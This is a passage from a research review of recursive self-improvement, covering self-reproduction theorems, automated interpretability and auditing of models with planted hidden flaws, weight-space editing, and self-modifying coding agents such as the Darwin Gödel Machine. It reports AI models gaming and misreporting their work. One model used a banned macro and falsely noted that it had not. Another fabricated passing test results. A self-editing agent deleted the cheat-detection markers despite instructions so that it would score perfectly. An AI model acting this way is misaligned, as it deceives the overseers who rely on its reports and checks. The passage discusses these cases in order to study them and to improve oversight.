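A result in the theory of computation, Kleene's second recursion theorem, guarantees that some program can apply all three to its own code. Each run produces a successor, which can do the same. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with this architecture. Their main theorems are narrower:

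- A program with this architecture can reach any source code whatever through a finite series of rewrites.
- A system that can make any chosen edit to any part of itself must have a similar architecture: a working body, a stored description of the whole body, and something that reads the description.
- No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary successor is an improvement.

The theorem that the program can reach any source code is weaker than it sounds. In the proof, the evaluator accepts every change, and the program goes through all possible strings until it finds the right one. For a target of only 1,000 bits, this takes about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rewrites, far more than any computer could perform. The theorem shows that the architecture doesn't permanently rule out any version, but not that the program will ever improve. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that a program could rewrite any safety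 rule stored in its own code, so a permanent rule must be enforced from outside. This is sensible advice, although a program that could remove a rule won't necessarily do so.

The theorem about architecture assumes that nothing outside the system supplies it with its own code and that the system computes every edit itself. The first assumption fails for language models in ordinary use. Their weights are in files that a scaffold can open, developers can provide the training code, and the operating system can make copies. Zhang and colleagues accept that a system with such help does not need their architecture. They don't count such a system as autonomous, but a laboratory that wants a better model has no reason to care whether it is.

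The assumption about edits excludes random mutation, which Zhang and colleagues place in von Neumann's degenerative range. This classification is hard to reconcile with von Neumann's own example, in which random changes to D can be harmless and heritable, or with the evolution of the human brain. The theorem also requires that a system be able to make any edit anywhere in itself, but a system could improve a great deal by changing only a few of its parts.

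Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that current language models have crossed their threshold. They present this as a judgement about architecture, not a consequence of the theorems. A model does not normally have access to its weights while running, and the weights are far too numerous to fit in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Each pass through the network also allows only a limited depth of computation. Experiments on whether models can report correctly on their own internal states have found some partial and unreliable self-knowledge.

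### Improvement by testing

None of these results stops a system from improving by trial and error. Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about its own proofs, so it doesn't affect a system that runs two versions on the same tasks and keeps the better one. No method can judge every program correctly, but a test with fixed tasks and a time limit always produces a score. Zhang and colleagues rely on such a limit when they stop the simulation after T steps.

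Testing also has limits. If a successor gets through 3,000 independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about once in 1,000 runs. That may be enough to show that it writes better code. But ruling out, with the same confidence, a disastrous action that occurs once in a million runs would take about three million trials that closely resemble real use. Mistakes also accumulate over many rewrites. If each accepted change has a 1% chance of containing a hidden flaw, 100 changes have a 63% chance of containing at least one.

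Some proofs may still be practical. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues that progress in program verification and language models makes it worth requiring proofs for self-modifications. The proof could cover a narrow property, such as never writing to certain files, while tests check whether the change is useful. If a fixed program outside the system checks the proofs, the system does not have to prove that its own reasoning is sound, so the Löbian obstacle does not arise. This approach suits source code, where a programmer can often state exactly what the code must not do. It is much harder to apply to a trained network, because nobody can yet express a property such as honesty in a formula about weights.

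## How AI systems read the internals of AI systems

Anyone who has a model's weights can record every number it computes. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer updates a list of a thousand or more numbers, the residual stream, and the final version of that list determines what the model writes next. These numbers, called activations, are hard to understand. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used AI models to interpret them, a practice known as automated interpretability.

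### Labelling neurons

A neuron is a small unit inside a layer that produces one number for each token. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2, a much weaker model:

1. GPT-4 reads passages of text marked with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short explanation, for example that the neuron responds to place names.
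2. GPT-4 then sees only the explanation and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
3. The explanation's score depends on how closely the predictions match the real activations.

OpenAI published labels for all 307,200 neurons. More capable explainers earned higher scores, but even GPT-4's explanations were worse than those people wrote.

Many neurons also seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In one image model, for example, a well-known neuron activated for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the activations as combinations of a much larger set of "features", each ideally representing one concept. *Automatically Interpreting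 Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) extended the labelling method to these features.

Nick Cammarata, who had started the 2023 project, argued in October 2026 that superposition was the wrong explanation for that image model. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he wrote that weak tools and flaws in the architecture had made its neurons look incoherent. The cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share.

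His colleagues at the company Goodfire tested the idea on a language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them. A judge model that saw only a neuron's description could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The judge's predictions of the neuron's strong activations could repair 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

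Comparison with random text is an easy test, since a vague label such as "legal language" would often pass. The descriptions also work best for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations made the model only 2.9% worse at predicting text, but that average could hide rare behaviour that matters a great deal.

A label can also predict when a neuron activates without describing what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that pushes a model towards the word "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. When Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to the output, they found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts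 at once in at most about 1% of cases.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center remains unconvinced. He wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). He and Cammarata could both be largely right, because researchers can label individual neurons accurately without understanding how millions of them work together.

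### Translating activations into words

Another approach is to train a language model to take activations as input and answer questions about them. Early versions of this method, called LatentQA, handled narrow topics such as the instructions a model had received. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained more general models.

An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model under study, the target. Its prompt contains an ordinary question and some placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, a program adds the target's recorded activations at the placeholder positions, and the oracle generates an answer in plain English. The training set has about a million examples. Some are questions about the target's instructions, others are yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest are requests for the words just before or after the recorded tokens. Training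 an oracle for a model with eight billion weights takes about ten hours on one high-end chip.

Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets. Twenty of these models gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best other method that used the models' internals. On models that followed hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracles' training data included no activations from fine-tuned models.

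However, activations carry a lot of information about the surrounding text, so an oracle may reconstruct the text and answer from that. An auditor could get the same answer by reading the text. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) wrote training questions that are harder to answer this way. Together with other changes, these questions raised the score on the paper's own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

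The new oracles still produce made-up details. To reduce these errors, Bauer and colleagues asked each question ten times and kept only the secret words on which at least eight answers agreed. This raised accuracy from 47% to 94% but meant discarding about four fifths of the cases.

Oracles need training questions with known answers, and for most of what goes on in a network nobody has any. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to do without them. Their autoencoder consists of two models. A verbalizer turns an activation *h* into a description, and a reconstructor tries to recover *h* from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make the reconstruction, *ĥ*, more accurate. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

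**FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)**

where *h̄* is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and always guessing the average scores 0. The autoencoders begin at about 0.3 to 0.4, after some practice on text summaries, and reach 0.6 to 0.8.

Descriptions can score well without being true, or even meaning what they appear to mean. For example, the two models could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. None of these changes made reconstruction much worse. A bigger problem is that the descriptions make many false claims about the text the target model is reading, and further training doesn't reduce them. The descriptions are more reliable on broad themes than on details, and claims that recur over several neighbouring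 tokens are more reliable than those that don't.

The descriptions can still reveal information missing from the target's answers. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to work out a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. It was nearly always more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so such tools may add less when the model is strong. Bazzani and Mossing also found that long training made the descriptions worse on some auditing tests while reconstruction kept improving.

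### Agents that audit models

In an auditing game, researchers give a model a hidden flaw and see whether an investigator can find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced these games in 2025, and *AuditBench* (2026) turned them into a benchmark of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a country. An AI agent questions a model over several turns, using whatever tool it has, then says what it thinks the hidden behaviour is. Researchers measure a tool's value by how much it changes the agent's success rate.

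Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with a natural language autoencoder were better than agents with other tools at finding the cause of a deliberately misaligned model's behaviour. Agents with the autoencoder could find the cause without seeing the data that had produced the behaviour.

Other results are less encouraging. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that activation oracles and similar tools have not clearly helped interpretability agents. Bazzani and Mossing cite a finding that several tools for reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Planted flaws may also be unusually easy to find, because researchers create them by fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says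 it is unclear whether success at finding planted flaws carries over to flaws that arise naturally.

Anthropic has found some natural cases in audits of its own models. In one, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a training task that prohibited them and added a line to its program stating that it had not used one. The autoencoder's descriptions presented that line as a way to mislead a grader, although the model had not written that this was its purpose. Such cases are suggestive, but nobody can check the description against what the model "really" had in mind, so Anthropic looks for support from other methods.

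*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows that an autoencoder trained on one model loses little accuracy on lightly fine-tuned versions of that model. Auditors could therefore check some successors without training a new autoencoder each time.

### Whether a model reads itself best

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared models that explain themselves with models that explain other models. They used existing interpretability methods to produce correct answers about what a model's features encode, how its activations affect one another and which input words change its output. They fine-tuned models on tens of thousands of these answers. A model trained to explain itself generally did so better than a different model trained to explain it, even when the other model was much more capable.

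This advantage need not involve self-observation. A copy of a model represents things in the same way as the original, so it has less to learn about the format of the original's representations. Activation oracles and verbalizers also start as copies of their targets, and they read activations that a program recorded earlier.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of whether a model can notice its own internal states as it runs. Anthropic ran the test in late 2025, using a method called concept injection. The researchers found a pattern of activations that represents a concept, such as text in capital letters. They told the model that they might inject a "thought", added the pattern on some trials but not others, and asked whether it noticed anything. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time,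 with few false alarms. It reported the injection immediately, before its own output could have given it a clue. Some other models detected injected concepts less often.

Injecting the pattern for bread into a model makes it more likely to mention bread whatever the question, so mentioning bread is weak evidence that the model noticed the injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) counts an answer as correct only if the model says that it noticed an injected thought and identifies it. An answer such as "I don't detect anything, I'm just having my usual thoughts about bread" counts as incorrect.

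*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tells the model that half the trials are controls, with no injection. A model that detected a fifth of the injections and never raised a false alarm would be right on 60% of these trials, while one that always said yes would be right on 50%. As the title indicates, the paper treats noticing an injection as largely independent of identifying its content. Introspection would then be useful for detecting that something had gone wrong, but a poor guide to what it was.

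For now, a specially trained copy of a model reads the model's internals better than the model itself does, which fits the result with Qwen3-8B and the essays.

### Reading weights directly

A network's weights determine what it would do with any input, while its activations show only what it does with a particular one. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small network as plain numbers. Without tools, it correctly identified the network as one that played the video game Breakout, with 99% confidence.

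In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) counts only four such games and three similar successes with networks that draw shapes. The prompts also labelled the game networks' inputs, for example as "agent" or "obstacles". In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) used three lines of code to turn the first layer into a heat map, and he thinks most people could recognize the games from it.

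In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) took such clues away by giving Claude Opus 5.5 all the weights of small image classifiers without naming the classes. Claude correctly named CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of animal and vehicle pictures, for networks trained on it, but also gave that answer for three networks trained on pictures of fast food. When Ahmed reordered one CIFAR-10 network's outputs, Claude still saw which outputs belonged together, but it assigned them classes according to the usual order, and every pair it interpreted was wrong. It was good at arithmetic on the first and last layers and filled in the rest from memory. Most of these results came from single runs on one model, and Ahmed didn't test Astra.

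Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, measured a wider range of skills on 42 tasks. Their software restricts how often agents can run the network, so that they can't simply try edits until one works. Scores run from 0 to 1:

| Task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Say what a network does from its weights | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Repair a faulty network | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Recognize repairs that are impossible | 0.49 | 0.26 |
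| Write a working network from nothing | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Compress a network without data | 0.21 | 0.22 |

GPT-6.1-sol attempted nine of the 13 repair tasks, so the two models' repair scores aren't strictly comparable. Opus scored 0.49 on impossible repairs, which is about what guessing would score. No agent repaired a language model nearly as well as a method that used gradients.

The high scores for writing networks are only weak evidence of an ability to read trained ones. Maier points out that Astra first devised a strategy for each game, such as working out where the ball will land, and then translated it into weights. That is closer to ordinary programming, where the programmer knows what every part is for.

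### From reading to changing

Researchers can also use the description of an activation to change the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the autoencoder's description suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and subtracted one result from the other. Adding this difference to the model's activations, a technique called steering, changed the rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house".

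Editing a model's weights changes it permanently, unlike steering, which lasts only as long as someone keeps adding the difference. In the best-known example, Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to make a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics without training it. Astra changed 0.016% of the model's weights and raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%.

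Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains how the edit worked. On 93% of the problems, the original model ran out of space before it could answer, typically because it kept repeating itself. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive and a repetitive version of the same reasoning, and compared the activations. The average difference gave a direction, *u*, in which the residual stream moves when the model is looping. Two layers contained columns of weights, *w*, that pushed activations along *u*, so Astra changed some of them:

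**w → w − α(u · w)u**

With α = 1 the push along *u* disappears, and with a larger α it reverses. Astra chose α = 6 for 64 columns in each layer. In its practice tests, this edit raised accuracy from about 9% to 55%, while an edit along a random direction reached 12.5%.

Astra found the direction in 15 minutes but spent about eight hours choosing the columns and the strength by trial and error. Barry replaced that search with a standard optimization method that took a few minutes, changed an eighth as many weights and did equally well. He also found a usable direction with a simple repetition detector and no language model. That direction brought the score to 47.8%, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in his tests.

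The edit removed an obstacle but did not teach the model mathematics. Astra could barely improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops. Other edits do add a skill. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) found that strong models could edit weaker ones to perform new tasks. In the runs the editors finished, the edited models did about as well as fine-tuned ones, partly because the editors drew on what they already knew about the tasks. The paper concludes that this kind of editing "adds legibility, not accuracy".

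A model can also cause changes to its own weights without reading them. In SEAL, a 2025 method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a language model writes training examples for itself, and ordinary gradient descent updates its weights. The model receives a reward if the updated version does better on a test. This requires the research skill of judging what makes good training material, but no knowledge of the model's own internals.

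### Whether understanding has made models more capable

The obvious objection is that AI has progressed very well through scale and trial and error, without this kind of understanding. GPT-4 was already far more capable than GPT-2 when Bills and colleagues used it to label GPT-2's neurons, so in that case capability made the understanding possible, rather than the reverse. If trial and error keeps working, a developer who wants a better model may do best to spend the money on more trials.

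People who argue that interpretability research has influenced model design often cite H3, an architecture from 2022. Researchers had found "induction heads", parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. H3's designers turned this behaviour into a small test, found that earlier designs without attention (the mechanism transformers use to compare tokens) did badly on it, and built a layer that could pass. H3 is a clear example of that influence, but the leading models are still transformers.

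In a more practical example from Anthropic, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user as a native Russian speaker, often before anything in the prompt indicated this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data, and then found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. Turing had hoped an experimenter would trace a weakness to its cause in this way instead of trying changes at random.

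Some developers want to use a model's internals throughout training. Goodfire's *Intentional Design* compares ordinary training to a control system without feedback. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Don’t Fight Backprop* (2026) describes Goodfire's early method for reducing false statements, which combines reinforcement learning with probes, small classifiers that read activations. But the model might learn to satisfy the probe while still making things up, and the probe would then no longer be useful for checking it.

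None of these cases produced gains close to those from scale. Developers can clearly make progress without understanding model internals, but their past success is weaker evidence about what that understanding could add, because it was scarce and expensive until recently. Agents can now run interpretability experiments on far more neurons than people could study by hand. To show that this speeds up progress, someone would have to compare it with ordinary methods at the same cost. Barry did this for Astra's edit, and the ordinary methods did about as well. Interpretability is more promising for finding faulty training data, since finding one bad batch by trial and error could mean retraining a large model repeatedly.

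## AI agents that rewrite their own code and keep what tests well

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that repeatedly rewrites its own scaffold and uses tests instead of the original Gödel machine's proofs. It began with one simple coding agent made up of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a short scaffold and two tools. One tool ran commands, and the other could edit a file only by overwriting all of it.

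### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The system stores its agents in an archive, which at first holds only the original agent. Each cycle has five steps:

1. A fixed program picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few working children.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code, the log of a task the parent failed and the hidden tests for that task. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
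3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on the main benchmark the best children attempt another 140.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

**w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)**

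where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is its number of working children. An agent that solves half its tasks and has nine working children gets a weight of 0.05. One that solves only a fifth of its tasks but has no children gets almost the same, 0.047. Weak agents therefore keep getting chances, which helps when a change is useful only in combination with a later one. The line of descent that led to the best agent included two drops in score.

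### Results, cost and transfer

In the main benchmark, SWE-bench, agents fix reported problems in real Python projects. After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks, up from 20%. A leading human-designed, open-source agent built on the same model solved 51%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

Most of the changes were ones a programmer might have made. The best SWE-bench agent could view selected lines and replace a single passage. It also checked whether it had changed anything besides test files, and tried again if it hadn't.

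Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the system removed. The Polyglot scores here come from a subset of the tasks, so they differ from those for the full benchmark:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

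Removing the archive hurt performance more than removing self-modification. When the original agent made every edit, the system still achieved nearly two thirds of the full gain on SWE-bench. The full run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the runs without the archive or without self-modification cost about $10,000 each. All the runs had the same number of cycles, so the comparison doesn't show which version would do best on the same budget.

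Some of the improvements also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved SWE-bench agent scored 59.5%, compared with 19% for the original agent. With o3-mini, the evolved agent scored 33% and the original 23%. But on Polyglot, the evolved agent gained only 1.3 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A version evolved only on Python tasks did about as well in other languages as one evolved on tasks in all the languages.

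The system could not change the models' weights, the benchmark, the rules for choosing parents or the instructions given to o1. The weights strongly affect the score. The Polyglot run used o3-mini to solve the tasks, and replacing it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the original agent's score from 14.2% to 32.0%. That was slightly higher than the score the agent reached with o3-mini after 80 cycles of self-modification.

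### Choosing parents by their descendants

Researchers have since built many variants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) surveys 31 works on scaffolds and self-evolving agents from 2025 and 2026 alone.

One problem with the original design is that a good coding agent may be bad at producing better ones. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that two earlier systems used to choose parents with how well the parents' descendants eventually did, and found correlations of only 0.27 to 0.44.

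The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead judges an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants, much as cattle breeders judge a bull by his daughters' milk. It estimates an agent's promise as a parent by dividing the number of tests the clade has passed by the number it has taken. Suppose agent A passed five of ten tests and its descendants passed 20 of 80, while agent B passed four of ten and its descendants 45 of 80. A's own score is higher, but B's clade has passed 54% of its tests and A's only 28%, so B is more likely to become a parent again.

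This estimate correlated much better with long-run improvement, at 0.63 and 0.78 on the two benchmarks. The system also tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop testing a poor one early. Its lead on SWE-bench was small, at 56.7% compared with 53.3% and 50% for the two earlier systems in the same study. The saving in processor time was more impressive, since its closest rival used 2.38 times as much.

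### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns failures into proposed changes, and the agents could not alter it. The agents could still get better at modifying themselves by getting better at coding, because editing an agent is a coding task. Getting better at reviewing papers would not improve an agent's self-modification in the same way.

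*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes programs with one part that does a task and another that edits the whole program, including itself. During the runs, these hyperagents added a tracker that compared scores across generations and a memory for notes about past changes. In one note, a hyperagent wrote that an attempt to make a paper reviewer less harsh had gone too far, because the reviewer then accepted 94% of papers, and it proposed clearer grounds for rejection.

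Hyperagents scored 26.7% on Polyglot, no better than the Darwin Gödel Machine. Their score at predicting whether conferences had accepted papers rose from 0% to 71%, although the original agent scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format. The unmodified Darwin Gödel Machine also scored 0%. A version that people had adapted by hand scored 59%, which was not statistically significantly different from the hyperagents' score. The main advantage of hyperagents was therefore that nobody had to adapt them to each task.

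The strongest 2026 result for a self-editing agent came from basing each edit on better evidence. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) raised the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only its scaffold. The same scaffold scored 96.9% with the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Earlier systems usually diagnosed one failure at a time. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also compare an agent's attempts at different tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. Suppose a failed task depends on ten parts of the scaffold and one is faulty. A random guess at the faulty part is right 10% of the time. If a second task failed for the same reason and shares only three of those parts, a guess among those three is right 33% of the time. The comparison uses logs the system already has, so it requires no extra tests.

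### AlphaEvolve and the search for faster code

A language model can also propose changes to programs other than its own scaffold. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system that works this way. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator, a program that scores candidates. AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop:

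1. It selects earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
2. Gemini models propose edits. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a stronger one supplies fewer but better ones.
3. The evaluator runs the edited programs, starting with easy tests to eliminate bad ones cheaply.
4. Promising programs go into the database.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. It also worked on the software and chips that Google uses to train and run Gemini:

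| What AlphaEvolve improved | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| A matrix-multiplication kernel used in training | 23% faster on average |
| Gemini's total training time, as a result | 1% shorter |
| A FlashAttention kernel used to run a finished model | 32% faster |
| Job scheduling in Google's data centres | 0.7% of computing capacity recovered |

A kernel is a small program that performs a particular calculation on a chip. A 23% speedup shortens its running time by about 19%. If that cut training time by 1%, the kernel accounted for only about 5% of training time, so speeding it up could never reduce training time by more than that. If every new generation of Gemini brought another 1% reduction, it would take 69 generations to halve the training time.

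AlphaEvolve can work on many components, so the total could be larger. It also cut the engineering time for the kernel to days. That work previously took weeks according to Google DeepMind (2025), or several months according to the white paper. But Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say the feedback loop for improving the next AlphaEvolve takes months.

Other groups have copied the method. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, matched or beat the original's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. This suggests the method doesn't depend on anything unique to Google, though it still needs someone to write the evaluator.

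### When the score is wrong

AlphaEvolve works only on problems where a program can score the answers, and a suitable score may be hard to write. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months finding the constraints and scores that led it to valid solutions. For paper review, hyperagents earned points by predicting conferences' decisions, which is easier to score than the quality of a review. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) identifies unreliable feedback as one of the main obstacles to recursive self-improvement.

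Agents can also make false reports or interfere with the scoring. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a command to run tests and made up results showing that they had all passed, without running anything. The fake log became part of the text the model was working from, so the model carried on as if its code had passed.

*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, one of the organizations behind the system, calls the fake log reward hacking. That seems too strong, because the benchmark ran its own tests separately, so the log could mislead the agent but couldn't make faulty code pass. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that the model tended to fabricate tool use when its context was very long.

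A later experiment produced a clear case of cheating. The researchers ran the system for 150 cycles with a new score that rewarded agents for not making up tool use. A program added special markers to the log whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's ordinary text, the agent lost points because the model was imitating a tool call.

One agent made real progress on the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score after only two modifications by deleting the code that added the markers, despite instructions not to change them. With no markers to find, the checker detected no invented tool use. The agents could not see the checker's code during this run, and agents cheated more often when they could see it.

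A system that kept only the highest scorer would have kept the cheat. The researchers caught it because the archive recorded every change as code that people could read. A similar trick in a model's weights would have been much harder to find.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) explores improvement without benchmark scores. It notes that a scaffold's code can be inspected before any test, but that inspection does not establish how well the agent will perform. Removing the score prevents agents from exploiting it, but the system then has less evidence that a change has helped.

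### Limits of a fixed model

A better scaffold can get much more out of a model, as the Qwen result shows. But the same model still proposes the changes and does the work, so agents built on it may share its blind spots, and an archive of them may contain less useful variation than its size suggests. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, 2026) tested 30 agents from one model family on 55 coding tasks. Most of the agents failed 23 of the tasks, and at least one task was solved by none of them.

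Bobadilla-Suarez also found that the gains from revision on a public benchmark shrank towards zero with each extra round. The tasks left at the end were fewer and harder, which may partly explain the decline. He suggests that rewriting the scaffold could postpone the limit by giving the agent new kinds of changes to try. He proposes an experiment to test this but does not run it.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes a more abstract limit, which is that self-modification doesn't extend what a system can compute in principle. A single fixed program with access to the same model, code and test results could simulate the whole Darwin Gödel Machine, including every rewrite. This limit matters little in practice, because the simulation could be far too slow or expensive to use, and developers want a faster route to a good agent.

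The Darwin Gödel Machine could in principle rewrite the code that trains its model, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues left this for later because of the computing it would need. Each test of a child would include a training run, so the cycle would become much slower and more expensive.

### How much is evolution and how much is diagnosis

The archive meets all three conditions for evolution. Child agents differ from their parents, inherit most of their code, and have more children of their own if they do well. But in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a model reads the log, identifies a weakness and suggests a fix, as Turing's experimenter would, so the proposed changes are far from random mutations.

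Selection is still necessary because the diagnoses and edits are often bad. Only 51% of the child agents in the full SWE-bench run had basic code-editing ability, even though each came from a deliberate attempt at improvement. No comparison run removed the diagnosis, for example by asking for an arbitrary change instead, so the diagnosis's share of the gain is unknown.

AlphaEvolve provides some evidence that both parts matter. On two mathematical problems, the results got worse when Novikov and colleagues removed either the database of earlier programs or the prompts' background information. FunSearch, its predecessor, used small models and needed millions of proposals, whereas AlphaEvolve needs thousands. Better-informed proposals probably explain much of that difference, but AlphaEvolve also changed larger pieces of code and ran longer tests.

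In these systems, evolution keeps partial successes and filters out mistakes, while diagnosis makes the search practical. This requires understanding source code and test results, but not what the model's weights compute.

### Whether the ability to improve keeps growing

Benchmark scores can rise for a while even if the agent making the edits never changes, so a rising score doesn't show that a system is getting better at improving itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine offers some indirect evidence that its agents did get better at this. When agents edited themselves, 51% of the new agents could edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made every edit.

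Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested the ability more directly. They took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and gave them an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the editing part and let it produce up to 50 new agents. The measure, called improvement@50, is how much better the best of these scores than the starting agent:

| What the researchers transferred | Improvement@50 |
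|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| The part that does the task | 0.10 |
| The part that makes the edits | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

This result is the best evidence here that a system can learn to improve other agents and apply that skill to a new task. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from a simple repair. But the original editor did not reliably make even that repair in 50 attempts.

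The advantage largely disappeared when the editors could keep changing. After 200 cycles, hyperagents with earlier experience scored 0.64 on the grading task and those starting from scratch scored 0.61, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experienced hyperagents had a head start, but there is no clear evidence that their gains continued to compound.

None of these systems has been shown to keep getting better at improving over many generations. A run of 80 cycles contains fewer than 80 successive generations, because the agents form a branching tree and about half of them cannot edit code. A better test would freeze the editors from several points along one line of descent and give each the same starting agent, task and budget. The ability to improve would be growing if later editors kept producing larger gains. Gains that rose once and then levelled off might mean only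 that the system had picked up a few useful habits, such as keeping notes and tracking scores.

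## When each improvement speeds up the next: the mathematics

In 1995, the economist Charles Jones published an equation to explain the growth of technology in a whole economy. It is the starting point for most recent models of whether gains in research ability can outpace the growing difficulty of AI research.

### The standard model

Let A be algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If A doubles, developers can reach that level with half the compute. Research raises A at the rate

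**dA/dt = c × L^λ × A^(1 − β)**

where L is the amount of research labour and c is a constant that reflects how productive the researchers are. The two exponents describe what holds research back:

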